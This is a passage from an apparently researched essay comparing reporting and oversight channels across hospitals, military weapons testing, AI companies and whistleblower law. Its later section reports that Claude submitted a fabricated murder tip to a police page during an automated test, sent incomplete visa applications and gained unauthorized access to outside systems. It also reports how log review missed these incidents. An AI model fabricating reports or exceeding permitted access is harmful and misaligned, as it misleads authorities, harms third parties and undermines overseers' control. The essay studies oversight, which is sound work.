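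Other research on executive visits is not much more encouraging. Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* describes a review that Singer co-wrote. The best-designed studies in the review found little or no improvement. Results were better where leaders followed up on what they heard and staff already felt safe speaking up.

The Harvard School of Public Health press release *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals* concludes that organizations should act on known problems instead of collecting reports they can't act on. That is good advice for broken equipment and badly placed drugs, but it's riskier for autonomous systems, whose worst faults may be rare and hard to fix. Nurses' ratings over 18 months would rise if a hospital silenced an alarm's repeat alerts but would hardly change if it prevented one disaster. NASA's analysts read hundreds of reports for each alert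 they send, and they probably couldn't find the important reports without collecting the rest. So an organization probably needs to fix easy problems quickly so that people keep reporting them, and have somebody else search for the rare ones.

### Letting soldiers try a weapon first

Armed forces can also get operators' opinions before they buy a system. The engineers who built fighter pilots' own limits into Auto-GCAS did this during design. The US military does it late in development, through operational testing. The law defines this as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A manufacturer's experts can't operate the weapon in the test unless they would also operate it in war.

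The people in charge of these tests are separate from those in charge of the purchase. Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational testing in 1983 because it worried that the services were testing their own purchases too gently. The office's director approves the test plans for major weapons and reports on the results to the secretary of defense and Congress. By law, a major program normally can't go into full production until it has been through this process.

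The director can't cancel a program, however. Acquisition officials, the secretary of defense and Congress can, and they can also continue one despite a bad report. In 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York, an antiaircraft gun aimed by radar and computer, after tests showed it was little better than existing weapons. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

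Operators' experience can reach the people who fund a system, as it did with a non-autonomous Army headset that projects maps and other information in front of a soldier's eyes. In a 2022 test, many soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain or nausea. Congress then refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy thousands more headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better version.

These cases show that test results can stop a purchase. Most other methods lack comparable evidence. The cases don't show how often officials overrule bad results, or how many good weapons short tests have delayed. A test also helps only if its lessons reach the crews, which didn't happen with Patriot.

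Independent testing can also shrink. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. An office that small can cover fewer programs or look at each one less closely. Software also makes testing harder, because an update can change how a weapon behaves after soldiers have tested it. A crew's approval of one version of an AI targeting system therefore doesn't apply to the next.

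### Surveys and hotlines at AI companies

AI companies don't have an outside office that must test a model with typical users before its release. Anthropic's surveys of staff who have tried a new model come closest to such a test.

Unlike a hotline, a survey reaches people who have useful knowledge but no complaint. For example, an engineer who thinks a model is close to doing a junior researcher's job has no wrongdoing to report. METR found one of Anthropic's surveys weak. Anthropic could improve the next one by having an outsider collect the answers anonymously, following up equally with people on both sides of the question, and deciding in advance which result would delay a release. These changes would be inexpensive, but nobody has tested whether they would produce more accurate assessments.

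Anthropic and OpenAI have internal channels for complaints. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. The officer also shares responsibility for deciding how risky a model is, so an engineer who thinks the decision was wrong may have to complain to one of the people who made it. OpenAI set up a hotline in 2024. Until May of that year, it had used its exit paperwork to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. Employees who remember this may be slow to trust the hotline.

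### What the law protects in late 2026

California's SB 53, the first American state law written for developers of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids these developers to punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and normally tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter.

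The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out contractors and most engineers who just use agents. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Other California law protects employees in general when they report legal violations, but an engineer who thinks a model is unreliable may not be able to point to any law it breaks.

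EU law covers more people. Its whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true. Since August 2, 2026, these laws have included the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. People can also report directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. A nurse at a European hospital could therefore have protection that an engineer at a Californian AI company lacks, though only if the problem is a breach of the law.

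Companies can face fines under SB 53, but the state can't stop a release because an employee raised a concern. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act, after its own investigation. Neither law has been in force long enough to show whether it leads employees to share more of what they know. The interviews with silent employees also suggest that people can have a right to complain without feeling able to use it.

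### A false murder tip

Reports can stall even when nobody is afraid to make them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the testers had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not ruled out submitting forms.

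| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude sends the tip, and the police department's email system marks it as spam |
| July | Anthropic starts reviewing old test records, beginning with cybersecurity tests |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip and stops the test |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its account, and the police call the delay "unacceptable" |

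This timeline comes mostly from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. During the first delay, the knowledge sat in a log that nobody had read. Hierarchy and fear had little to do with that delay, because the test ran by itself and there was no operator in the usual sense whose warnings a boss could ignore.

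Anthropic had put the random-page test near the end of its review because it seemed less risky than the cybersecurity tests. That order was reasonable, and some hospitals worked on their highest-scoring problems first for the same reason. But putting the riskiest-seeming work first only works if people already have a good idea of where the problems are. A reviewer who also read a small random sample from every kind of test would have had some chance of finding the tip sooner. Airlines do something similar when they send observers on flights that nobody expects to go wrong.

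Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. None was processed. If someone had noticed the first, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

An outsider helped uncover a more serious case. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found those records in August while assembling files to share with METR. Anthropic found the incident itself, but might not have done so then if it hadn't had to prepare the files for METR.

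Anthropic then had software scan about 481 million records and Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. On September 9, the company reported no other incident as bad as those four. It found the false tip 19 days later. This doesn't contradict the earlier report, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the later cases as much less severe, with minimal real-world impact. But a company that searches for the worst incidents can easily overlook a smaller one that matters a great deal to the people affected, in this case a murder victim's family.

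The last nine days are harder to excuse. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but it had known enough to stop the test on the day it found the tip. NASA's analysts can send an alert before a report's final analysis is done, and Anthropic could have sent a short warning while it checked the details. The delay did no practical harm this time, because a spam filter had kept detectives from seeing the tip. But the filter also hid the problem from the police, the only other people who could have reported it.

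Anthropic had the power to stop the activity, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior (Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It also notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House (Fortune (2026), *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). SB 53 would probably not have required any of this, because a false tip in a spam folder is far below the law's threshold for a critical safety incident. For the same reason, the law might have given little protection to an engineer who found the tip in July, was ignored, and went to the attorney general.

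### Which methods work?

The methods differ most in whether anyone has to answer and whether a bad report can delay a system.

| Method | Protection of the reporter | Independence | Who must answer | Feedback to the reporter | Power to delay deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Names removed, limited immunity | High: NASA, which can't punish pilots | Nobody | Proof of filing, public newsletter | None |
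| Observers on flights | No names, no discipline | Moderate: airline and pilots agree on the rules | The airline, if it has promised to | Usually a summary for all pilots | None |
| Executives' ward visits | Little: staff speak to their bosses in person | None | A senior manager, if the hospital assigns one | Depends on the manager | Executives can act at once |
| Military operational tests | Little: soldiers take part as a duty | High, but with fewer staff since 2025 | Acquisition officials, before the secretary and Congress | Not guaranteed | Strong, though officials can overrule bad results |
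| AI companies' staff surveys | Depends on whether the survey is anonymous | Low | Officials who assess the model | Not guaranteed | The company can delay a release |
| SB 53 | Anonymous channel and ban on retaliation, for some staff | Internal channel or attorney general | The company | Monthly at large developers | None |
| EU whistleblower law | Confidentiality and ban on retaliation, for most workers | Internal channel or public authority | Whoever receives the report | Normally within three months | The Commission can restrict a model that breaks the law |

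The best evidence is on executives' visits, which on average didn't help. They worked better when a senior manager had to get problems fixed, but that is only a correlation. Military tests have clearly changed some decisions. The evidence for observers on flights includes a before-and-after comparison, while the evidence for ASRS is mainly individual hazards that somebody fixed after an alert. Commercial flying has become much safer since 1976, but so much else has changed that nobody can measure how much ASRS contributed.

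AI companies' surveys, hotlines and legal protections could plausibly get operators' knowledge to decision makers, but this hasn't been shown yet. They resemble methods that seem to have helped elsewhere, but they lack important parts. SB 53, for example, provides better feedback than ASRS but protects far fewer of the people who use the systems every day. AI companies have no equivalent of NASA to collect reports of small failures from all of them and pass on the warnings without names. An engineer who sees an agent submit a form it shouldn't have has no such channel for warning other companies, much like the United crew in October 1974.

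A trial could measure the most important outcome, whether decision makers end up with a more accurate view of the system. A hospital group could randomly choose half of its hospitals, where an outside team would collect nurses' reports about a sepsis alarm and a named executive would have to answer each report within two weeks. Six months later, researchers could compare how accurately executives in the two groups estimated the alarm's errors. The trial in the wards measured only whether nurses thought things were improving, not whether executives learned more about their hospitals from their visits.
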